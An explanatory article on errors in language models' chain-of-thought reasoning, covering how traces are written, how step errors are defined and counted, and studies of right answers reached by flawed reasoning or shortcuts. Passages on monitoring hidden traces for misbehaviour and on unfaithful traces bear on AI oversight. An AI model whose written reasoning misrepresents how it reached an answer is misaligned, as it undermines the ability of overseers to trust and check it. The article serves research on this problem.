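# Errors in chain-of-thought reasoning: how common they are and what they mean for reading a model's reasoning

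## Written reasoning in language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. People mostly use these programs to answer questions, and since about 2022 they have often had the model write intermediate steps in ordinary language before it gives the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and they call one complete chain, from question to final answer, a trace. Writing the steps makes models more accurate on hard problems, but a trace can contain a false statement or an invalid inference and still end in the right answer. Anyone who reads traces to check an answer or to watch what a model is doing therefore has to know how common such errors are and how much they matter.

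### How a model writes a step

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model's written reasoning comes from the same loop as any other text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at the level of whole steps, with a model that takes the problem and all the steps so far and produces the next step.

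Each written step therefore becomes input to the steps after it. A word problem from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, makes this concrete. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The model's chain, slightly reworded, runs to three lines:

> The cafeteria starts with 23 apples.
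> It uses 20 for lunch, which leaves 23 − 20 = 3.
> It buys 6 more, which makes 3 + 6 = 9.

When the model writes the third line, the 3 from the second line is already in its input, so the model can reuse it without recalculating it. If the second line had ended in a 4, the model would have had a 4 in its input to build on instead. When Wei and colleagues prompted the model for only the answer, it gave 27.

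Writing out steps helps partly because of how these models compute. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, point out that a model does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, because it has a fixed number of layers. If it must answer at once, it does no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Writing intermediate text lets the model run more times and gives it somewhere to keep partial results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading reasoning traces for safety purposes, calls this working memory and argues that for sufficiently difficult tasks the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has to use its chain of thought this way.

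The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that written workspaces in general preserve earlier results for later steps but do not check whether each step follows from the one before. The text would preserve a wrong 4 just as well as a correct 3.

A language model continues from the earlier text in the same way regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can therefore stop a model, change a line of its trace and let it carry on. The restarted model cannot tell the altered trace from its own, according to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii. Several of the experiments on what happens after an error depend on this method.

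### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Wei and colleagues trace the idea of having a model write out its working to research from 2017 that used explanations in ordinary language to solve algebra problems. The version that led most directly to current practice came in 2021, when Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carried 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving an 8, and finally the answer, 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while larger models did better than smaller ones when they had a scratchpad.

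Special training was not always necessary. When Nye and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt of a large model, the scratchpad raised its accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used prompting alone for word problems and common-sense questions. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, with the steps written out in ordinary language, and the model then wrote steps for the new question too. This more than doubled the score of the largest models they tried on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that many studies of reasoning errors also use.

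In one control experiment, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, to test whether extra computation alone was enough. In another, the model gave its answer before the steps. In both cases it did about as well as with ordinary prompting without any steps, which suggests that the gain came from meaningful text written before the answer. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them. Wei and colleagues listed among the limitations that even large models are not guaranteed to reason correctly, and that incorrect reasoning may lead to a right or wrong answer.

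Prompting of this kind does not change the model. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward depends on the individual steps, so it can catch a mistake in the middle of a trace that still reaches the right answer (*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, 2025).

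OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1 learns through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one is not working, but did not describe the reward used in this training.

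The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller description of its training method four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero received a reward for a correct final answer, checked by a rule or by running code against tests, and a reward for putting its reasoning between the right pair of markers. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of that reasoning. For each question the model wrote sixteen responses, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

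The traces also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In an example DeepSeek published, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with one square root inside another. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation and works on it for a while. Then it writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation, a move known as backtracking.

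R1-Zero is an unusually pure case of training on final results. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added training on readable example traces, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary for the user, while the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning. None of these additions scored whether a step was correct, and on problems in mathematics, code and logic, the reward still came from the final result.

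A reasoning model's trace is thus quite different from the three lines about apples. OpenAI's current developer documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. A trace that long may include guesses, checks, and whole attempts that the model later drops.

### Raw trace, summary and written solution

In the 2022 form of chain-of-thought prompting, the chain was the first part of the reply, and the reader saw everything the model wrote. Reasoning models divide the reply into reasoning and a final answer. The reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes before the answer, and only special tokens mark for the software where one ends and the other begins, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explained in a blog post of August 2026. This division lets a company show users the answer and withhold the reasoning, as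 most of the large American developers do.

The raw trace is the text the model generates between the markers. This text feeds back into the loop, and the model draws on it when it answers. With o1, OpenAI decided not to show users the raw trace. The company wanted to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, and believed this meant not training the model on what is acceptable to say there. It did not want users to see text produced without such training. It also cited competitive advantage.

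A company may show a summary instead of the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, as does OpenAI for the models it runs itself.

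The written solution comes after the reasoning, in the part of the reply meant for the user. Examples include a proof set out in numbered steps and a chatbot's explanation to a pupil. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the model's reasoning is a few terse lines of division that end in 21. The written solution starts over with a heading, names the Euclidean algorithm and explains the method. Although both look like the model's reasoning, neither is the raw trace.

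An error in one of these texts may not appear in the others. A model can make a mistake in its raw trace, notice it and write a solution without it. A summary may also omit the mistake, since it is normally much shorter than the trace. Anthropic warns customers that the number of tokens they pay for will not match the number they see. A summary could also introduce its own mistake, which would not affect the answer because the reasoning model never receives the summary. Without the raw trace, a reader who finds an error in a summary cannot tell whether the model made that error in its reasoning.

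This limits what outsiders can study. Raw traces are available from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host its open-weight gpt-oss models should pass on the raw chain, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not provide. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a service that returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer. For the leading closed models, researchers outside the company usually have only the written solution or a summary. Published error rates therefore refer to different kinds of text, and a rate for written proofs cannot be used as a rate for raw traces.

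### Two uses of a trace

People read traces for two purposes, one of which is to check the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A trace that does this justifies its answer, because a reader who accepts each step has grounds to accept the result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where a pupil needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. It is much harder to spot solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route than to throw out those with a wrong answer. When the purpose is to check the answer, it doesn't matter where the steps came from, so a proof the model had memorised from a textbook would do just as well.

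People also read a chain of thought to find out how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that could help locate errors in the reasoning, though they added that fully accounting for the underlying computation remained an open question. Google now advises developers who get an unexpected response to read the thought summaries to see how the model arrived at its conclusion. OpenAI plans to monitor hidden chains for signs of manipulation, which it says requires the chain to be "faithful and legible". Faithfulness usually means how accurately a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains of thought give an impression of transparency that can mislead.

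In the apple example, the written steps justify the answer of 9 only if 23 − 20 is 3 and 3 + 6 is 9. For the steps to be a true record of how the model produced the answer, the model must have actually subtracted 20 and then added 6, rather than reaching 9 some other way and writing plausible arithmetic around it.

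## What counts as an error in a chain of reasoning

A reader needs a rule for when a step is wrong before checking whether the written steps support an answer. The rule hardly matters in the apple problem, because anyone can check whether 23 − 20 is 3. Longer chains contain skipped steps, abandoned attempts and correct arithmetic on wrong numbers. Research groups have written different rules for these, so two groups could read the same traces with equal care and report quite different error rates.

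### Kinds of error

A step can be wrong because it states something false. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a step that says Albert Einstein died in 1965, when he died in 1955. If the question gives the right year, the model has contradicted its source. If earlier steps state that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the model has drawn an invalid inference from true premises. The false sentence is the same in both cases, so a judge has to look at what came before it to tell which mistake the model made.

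An invalid inference is harder to spot when its conclusion happens to be true. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. One question was, in effect, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of the resonance falls. The frequency does fall, but the reason is that the mute adds mass, and the model's argument was about the wrong quantity. A false premise can also lead to a true conclusion by luck. The annotation guidelines in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a paper on how models handle familiar puzzles, put such cases in a separate category called "fortuitous correctness".

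Missing justification is a matter of degree. Lee and Hockenmaier imagine a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing so far explains where the 42 came from. Cutting a line out of a correct trace also makes the next line unexpected, although a reader could still deduce it from the question and the earlier lines. How much a trace may leave out depends on the reader. The survey mentions a collection of science explanations in which one group of researchers counted "a part of something is present in that thing" as a necessary step and another group did not.

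An omission can invalidate a proof. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade olympiad solutions by three leading models of the time, step by step. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases but dealt with only one, and the mathematicians marked the step wrong. When a proof as a whole leaves out a case, though, there is no step to mark, because the error is missing text.

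A propagated error is wrong only because of an earlier error. In an example from the same guidelines, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. The addition in step 2 is correct, but the result should have been 7. A step that only repeats an earlier false claim is harder to classify, and two papers from 2026 treat it in opposite ways. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a repeated false medical claim as an error in the new step too. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, does not count a bare restatement as an error, but it does count a step that relies on the false claim, such as one that uses a wrongly reported dog's bark to choose an answer.

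Models also try ideas and drop them. Yeadon and colleagues do not count this as an error in itself. A model may apply conservation of energy, find that it does not help, and move on. If the model applies it incorrectly, they count that as an error even if nothing later depends on it. *InT* (2026), a paper on finding which step caused a failure, uses nearly the opposite rule and counts an error as critical only if no later step corrects or disputes it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the older assumption, that a chain is correct only if every step is correct, holds only for traces that never go back to repair something.

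Proof by contradiction is the clearest case in which a false line is not an error. To show that no square number has the form 4n + 3, a model might write "suppose m² = 4n + 3 for some integer m". An even m, written 2k, has the square 4k², which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4. An odd m, written 2k + 1, has the square 4k² + 4k + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Neither leaves 3, so no such m exists. The supposition is false, but the proof depends on it. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, label such a line an assumption, a premise marked in the text as not necessarily true, and the steps under it rely on it. They argue that judges should treat deliberate falsehoods differently from normal errors. In 1,260 traces, their method found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which the model searched through options by assuming one after another. A slip in the algebra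 under the supposition, such as losing the 4k, would still be an ordinary error.

### The first error in a worked example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, published 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts had marked the earliest wrong step. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reasoned like this, in shortened form:

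1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, which means cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This makes n = 28, which is wrong because the cosine of 208° is about −0.883 and the cosine of 28° is about +0.883. The first error is in step 3, which the dataset labels 2 because it counts from zero. Step 3 begins with a true statement, that the cosine curve is symmetric around 180°. But that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into the right answer, 152°. The formula in the trace has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ.

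Step 4 is true on its own, but the −28° is there only because of the mistake in step 3, and the step takes the trace further towards the wrong answer. The conclusion n = 28 is false, although it follows from the lines above it. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps after the first error "ambiguous or debatable", and asked their experts to mark only the earliest error.

Other groups treat the steps after the first error differently. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a dataset with everything after the first wrong step deleted. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that builds on an error as wrong. If the conclusion n = 28 counts as a fifth step, the first method gives one wrong step out of three, and the second gives three out of five.

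Neither policy suits a model that corrects itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, therefore count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it, and as right if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. If the model had continued the cosine trace by testing 28° on a calculator, finding that the sign was wrong and starting again from 208°, the new steps would count as correct.

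### Linking steps to their premises

These rules all require the judge to know which earlier steps a given step builds on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) record those links in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to check it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Linking each step to its premises turns the chain from a numbered list into a graph.

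The method then separates original errors from propagated ones in three stages. First, a language model identifies the premises of each step. It then checks the step by itself for mathematical errors, and checks it against its premises for logical inconsistency, with the rest of the trace hidden. Finally, a program traces the links between steps and labels a step an "accumulation error", the paper's term for a propagated error, if it passed both checks but depends on a wrong step, directly or through other steps. In the cosine trace, step 3 would be the original error and n = 28 a propagated one. Step 4 would probably be labelled correct, because checking that cos(−28°) = cos 28° does not require step 3.

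In tests on four sets of mathematics problems, the larger models found roughly 90% or more of the premises. Hiding everything except the premises also made models better at classifying steps, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The gain was largest for propagated errors. On wrong-answer traces from GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of propagated errors when it saw the whole trace and 58% when it saw only the premises it had picked out, but it also misjudged more of the correct steps when it saw only those premises. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Mukherjee and colleagues checked a sample by hand and disagreed with 5 of 71 error labels.

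Premise links also help decide whether an error is load-bearing, meaning that the written argument for the final answer depends on it. An error is not load-bearing if no chain of links connects it to the answer, but it may not be load-bearing even if a chain does. In one of the Durham solutions, a calculation in theoretical physics, the model put an incorrect factor into two parts of a product. The factor was either +1 or −1, so it cancelled when the parts were multiplied together. A graph would show the error linked to the answer, but Yeadon and colleagues classed it separately from the load-bearing errors, as one to which the conclusion was robust.

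### Four rates

Once a judge has marked the steps, there are several ways to turn the marks into a percentage. Take an invented set of ten traces with ten steps each, in which the judge marks propagated errors as wrong:

| Number of traces | Final answer | Wrong steps in each trace | Load-bearing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 0 | no |
| 2 | right | 1, in a side remark | no |
| 1 | right | 1, in the last inference | yes |
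| 2 | wrong | 4, one original and three propagated | yes |

Four rates follow from these marks:

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | wrong steps ÷ all steps | 11 ÷ 100 = 11% |
| Traces with any error | traces with at least one wrong step ÷ all traces | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| Process-error rate | right-answer traces with at least one wrong step ÷ all right-answer traces | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
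| Load-bearing share | right-answer traces with a load-bearing error ÷ all right-answer traces | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |

For these ten traces, 11% and 50% are both accurate error rates. If the judge counted only original errors, errors per step would drop to 5% and the other three rates would stay the same.

The gap between correct steps and fully correct solutions is just as wide in real data. Pandit and colleagues found that 58% of 1,860 steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct from beginning to end.

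The process-error rate leaves out solutions with wrong answers, because a wrong answer already shows that something failed. It suits a reader who wants to know how strongly a right answer indicates sound reasoning. The load-bearing share is closer to what most people mean by a right answer with a bad argument, and it can be far lower. Yeadon and colleagues found errors in 24 right-answer solutions, but only two of these had a load-bearing error. Measuring this share also requires judging what depends on what, which they consider less reliable than finding the first false step.

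### Step size and required rigour

The number of errors per step depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Many researchers split traces at blank lines, but models use blank lines inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model redo the breaks so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. The solutions then averaged about five to nine steps, depending on the problem set. Lee and colleagues split traces much more finely, dividing even a single sentence if it contains both a calculation and a plan to double-check the result. Split this way, traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME problems averaged 456 pieces.

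In the cosine trace, one of the four paragraphs, step 3, is wrong. Split into clauses, it contains a true remark about symmetry, a false formula, an application of that formula to 208°, and a correct subtraction. Counting by clause therefore gives two errors instead of one, an original error in the formula and a propagated error in its application.

Dividing a trace into steps differently does not change whether it contains an error, so the three rates that count traces are safer in this respect, but they are sensitive to trace length. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a trace of n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten steps and 99% for 456. Real errors are not independent, but this example shows why "contains an error" means little for a very long trace.

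All four rates depend on how much rigour the annotators required. Zheng and colleagues had their experts look for mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors. Completeness errors include a missing condition or justification that affects whether the solution is valid. The Durham study does not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error merely because the justification is incomplete. If a solution correctly states that a series converges and relies on that without proving it, an expert working for Zheng and colleagues could mark the step as an error, but a Durham annotator would not.

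Under the Durham rules, any false statement counts as an error, even if the requested result does not need it or the model later repairs it. The annotators recorded the earliest false step, whether or not it caused the wrong answer. In one example from their instructions, the model misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2, uses 2R consistently from then on, and makes a separate mistake in step 7. The correct label is step 2, even though the mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. A process-error rate from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a rate from the other, even before allowing for the different subjects and models.

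A judge can also be too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an automated checker on 21 proofs. The checker caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because the proof needed to invert the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the stated definition allowed those entries to be zero. The human expert had assumed that matrices of this type have positive diagonals. The objection was fair under the literal definition, but a mathematician in the field would probably never have noticed the gap.

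### How far annotators agree

Even when they follow the same rules, people agree much more on whether a trace contains an error than on where it is. In the Durham pilot, six annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Average pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.859 on whether the reasoning contained an error. It was only 0.434 on the exact step of the first error, or 0.643 when neighbouring steps counted as a match. In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

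For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a structured debate between two language models. The two sources agreed on whether a solution contained an error for 79.3% of the solutions that both had covered. When both named a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which source had proposed which label. This adjudication matters most for the solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, where it produced 16 of the 24 labels.

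Zheng and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level mathematics label each solution, with a reference solution for comparison. If the three did not all agree, up to two more experts joined until three had given the same label. The researchers dropped solutions that never received three matching labels, about 30% of the total. Among those that remained, the first three experts had agreed on 96% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 48% of the flawed solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

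This filter probably lowers the published error rates, because it is more likely to remove flawed solutions than correct ones. Experts who find no error all give the same label, but those who find an error must also choose the same step to agree.

Agreement on the type of error is even weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues merged mathematical and logical errors into one category because models kept confusing them. The Durham pilot also asked annotators for the type of error, but about three quarters of their answers fell into two of the categories, and the main study dropped the question.

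## How often right answers in mathematics and physics come with flawed reasoning

Published figures for the share of right answers that come with flawed reasoning range from 3.5% to almost 97%. The lowest comes from grade-school word problems, and the highest from contest problems that small models rarely solved properly. When researchers tested three leading models from 2026 on hard physics questions, about one right answer in six contained an error somewhere, and about one in 77 depended on an error. These studies used very different problems, models and rules, so a percentage means little without details of the study's design.

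### Harder problems bring more errors

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues published counts that covered a wide range of difficulty. Their solutions came from twelve open-weight models of the Qwen and Llama families, all of them now far behind the leading models. For each of four problem sets, they took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and experts marked the earliest error in each solution. Among the solutions with right answers, the process-error rate rose steeply with difficulty:

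| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | With an error | Process-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | school competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiads | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiads | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rate rose this way for every model, and no model had a notably higher rate than the rest. Solutions to harder problems were somewhat longer, but the extra length explains little of the rise. GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps. If each step on the harder problems had carried the same risk of error as a GSM8K step, a nine-step solution would have contained an error only about 6% of the time.

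The percentages depend on how Zheng and colleagues built the sample. They balanced it so that neither the strongest nor the weakest models dominated. Weaker models therefore probably supplied more of the right answers to hard problems than they would in an ordinary test, which raises the rates. They also dropped solutions on which the experts could not agree, which probably lowers the rates. They did not ask the experts whether the final answer depended on the error, so the share of right answers that depended on one could be much smaller.

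### Contest answers without a valid proof

By 2025, reasoning models trained with outcome rewards were getting most contest answers right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 problems that ask for a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience checked the reasoning against official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different people. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the annotators accepted the reasoning on only 39.7% of the problems:

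| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Just over half of the right answers therefore came with reasoning that the annotators rejected. They failed a solution if any step contained a mistake, a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion. This strict standard is especially hard to meet on olympiad problems. For example, a problem might ask for every whole number with a certain property. A model can try small cases, spot the pattern and give the right answer without proving that the pattern always holds. Guo and colleagues classify this error as "solution by guess" and list guessing among the common failures.

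The zero for the IMO is based on only 13 solutions. Even if one in five such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would contain none about 5% of the time. The paper's introduction also gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws, while the results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The introduction's version is probably a mistake, since 30 of the 52 right answers had sound reasoning, which is 57.7%.

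Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found a smaller gap with a more lenient grading rule. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models and had 13 judges mark them as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. Their instructions specified which omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs.

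Most of the collection consists of olympiad and university contest problems, but one part can be used to compare answers with proofs. It contains 112 problems from four 2025 contests that require only a final answer. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, running a model again if necessary, and judges then graded the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on final answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

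Roughly 30% of o3's right answers, or perhaps a third, lacked a valid proof. This estimate takes the paper's stricter score for o3, 59.5%, as the share of all problems on which o3 gave both a right answer and a valid proof. The score could also be read as a share of o3's right answers, but the loss would then be about 40% rather than almost 30%.

Judging errors may account for some of Gemini's 8%. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge misjudges about 5% of proofs. If judges wrongly reject proofs as often as they wrongly accept them, Gemini's true loss would be nearer 3% or 4%, while o3's would hardly change. Invalid proofs were again more common on the harder of these 112 problems, and most common in geometry.

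A confident tone is almost no evidence that a proof is valid. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 that included a statement that the model had not solved the problem. All but five of those came from o3, and even o3 produced an incorrect proof more often than such a statement.

### Leading models on hard physics questions

The most recent expert-labelled counts for leading models come from a Durham study by Yeadon and colleagues that appeared in September 2026. From Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, they selected text-only physics questions that have an exact answer and need several steps of reasoning. After removing ambiguous or ill-posed questions, they had 79. They corrected the official answers to 14 of these. Without the corrections, a sound solution could have been marked wrong, and a flawed one that repeated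 the official mistake could have been marked right.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer. In 130 of these the labels show no error, and in the other 24, or 15.6%, they show at least one. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by the part the error played in the solution:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Share of right answers | Example |
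|---|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or repaired later | 8 | 5.2% | The model says that a certain matrix has rank one, then calculates its rank correctly several steps later |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | 4.5% | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| In a calculation, without changing the result | 7 | 4.5% | A wrong factor appears twice and cancels |
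| Load-bearing | 2 | 1.3% | The violin and eigenvalue questions |

Only the two solutions in the last row lacked a valid argument for the answer. On the violin question, which is about the mute, the model argued from the amplitude of the resonance instead of its frequency. Its answer was still right because both fall.

The eigenvalue question, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, was how many spin-2 Kaluza–Klein eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and it used a wrong frequency in its estimate. The two eigenvalues it took to be identical are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its total of three, including zero, was still correct, but the same reasoning would have given a wrong count for a threshold of 11.8.

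Yeadon and colleagues offer these two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such luck is. Treating the 154 solutions as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 11% to 22% for solutions with any error and under 1% to about 5% for those with a load-bearing error. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the people and models that set the labels had access to the correct answer and may have been more likely to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

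The labels cover only the written solutions, not any hidden reasoning that came first, so these rates do not carry over to raw traces.

### Right answers by luck

The figure of almost 97% comes from a very different sample. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) compared ways of training a small mathematics model, Mathstral-7B. Deng ran four small models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 4,096 times each on 90 AIME problems, then looked for problems that the newly trained model solved at least once and one of the other three never solved, or the reverse.

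The models reached the right answer in 239 attempts at these problems, 174 by the new model and 65 by older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently rated the reasoning without knowing which model had written it. They agreed on 228 attempts, and a further check by Claude and manual review settled the other 11. In 231 attempts (96.7%), the reasoning had flaws in steps the argument depended on. Six attempts were rigorous, and two had only minor flaws. All 65 attempts by the older models were flawed.

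An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses would include about four right answers. Models do not guess at random, but on problems far too hard for them, a few right answers in thousands of attempts are weak evidence of ability.

In one published example, a trained model has to count the triples of positive whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, and give the last three digits of the count. The model assumes that x³ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for x = 2, because 2³ is 8. This changes the problem, which the model then reduces to a sum of 27 numbers. It adds them as if they were evenly spaced, which they are not. Finally, it calculates 27 × 545 as 14,735 instead of 14,715 and gives the last three digits, 735, which is the right answer. If it had multiplied correctly, it would have answered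 715.

Such cases filled Deng's sample because it included only problems that at least one model had never solved, and lucky answers make up a larger share of right answers when sound solutions are rare. Suppose a model gets the right answer by luck once in 1,000 attempts, whatever the problem. If it also solves a problem soundly 90% of the time, lucky attempts make up about 0.1% of its right answers. If it solves a problem soundly only once in 10,000 attempts, they make up about 91%. One problem also supplied 74 of the new model's 174 right answers, and only five of those 74 were rigorous. The 96.7% figure describes small models working near the limit of their ability and should not be applied to the problems they usually solve, let alone to larger models.

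### Shortcuts with correct steps

A solution can also reach the right answer by a method that experts would not accept, even if no step is false. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution hacking". A solution counts as hacked if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut such as a numerical search, a guess, or a remembered formula that the solver was supposed to derive.

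Researchers examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three models judged the solutions, using instructions the researchers had tuned on labels from doctoral-level experts. Among right answers, the share judged to be hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that served as a weak reference. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

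Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also the three models in the Durham study, which found a load-bearing error in only 1.3% of right answers. Part of the difference is due to the subject. In a separate test of three strong models, Ren and colleagues found that 5.2% of right answers in physics were hacked, a much lower share than in mathematics. The rest probably comes mainly from what each study counts as an error. The Durham study accepts a true formula stated without derivation, while Ren and colleagues count it as a hack if deriving the formula was the point of the question.

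In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests numbers near it and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model searched for the primes instead of using the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves that the answer is correct. The steps therefore justify the answer, although an examiner who wants to test number theory might still reject the solution.

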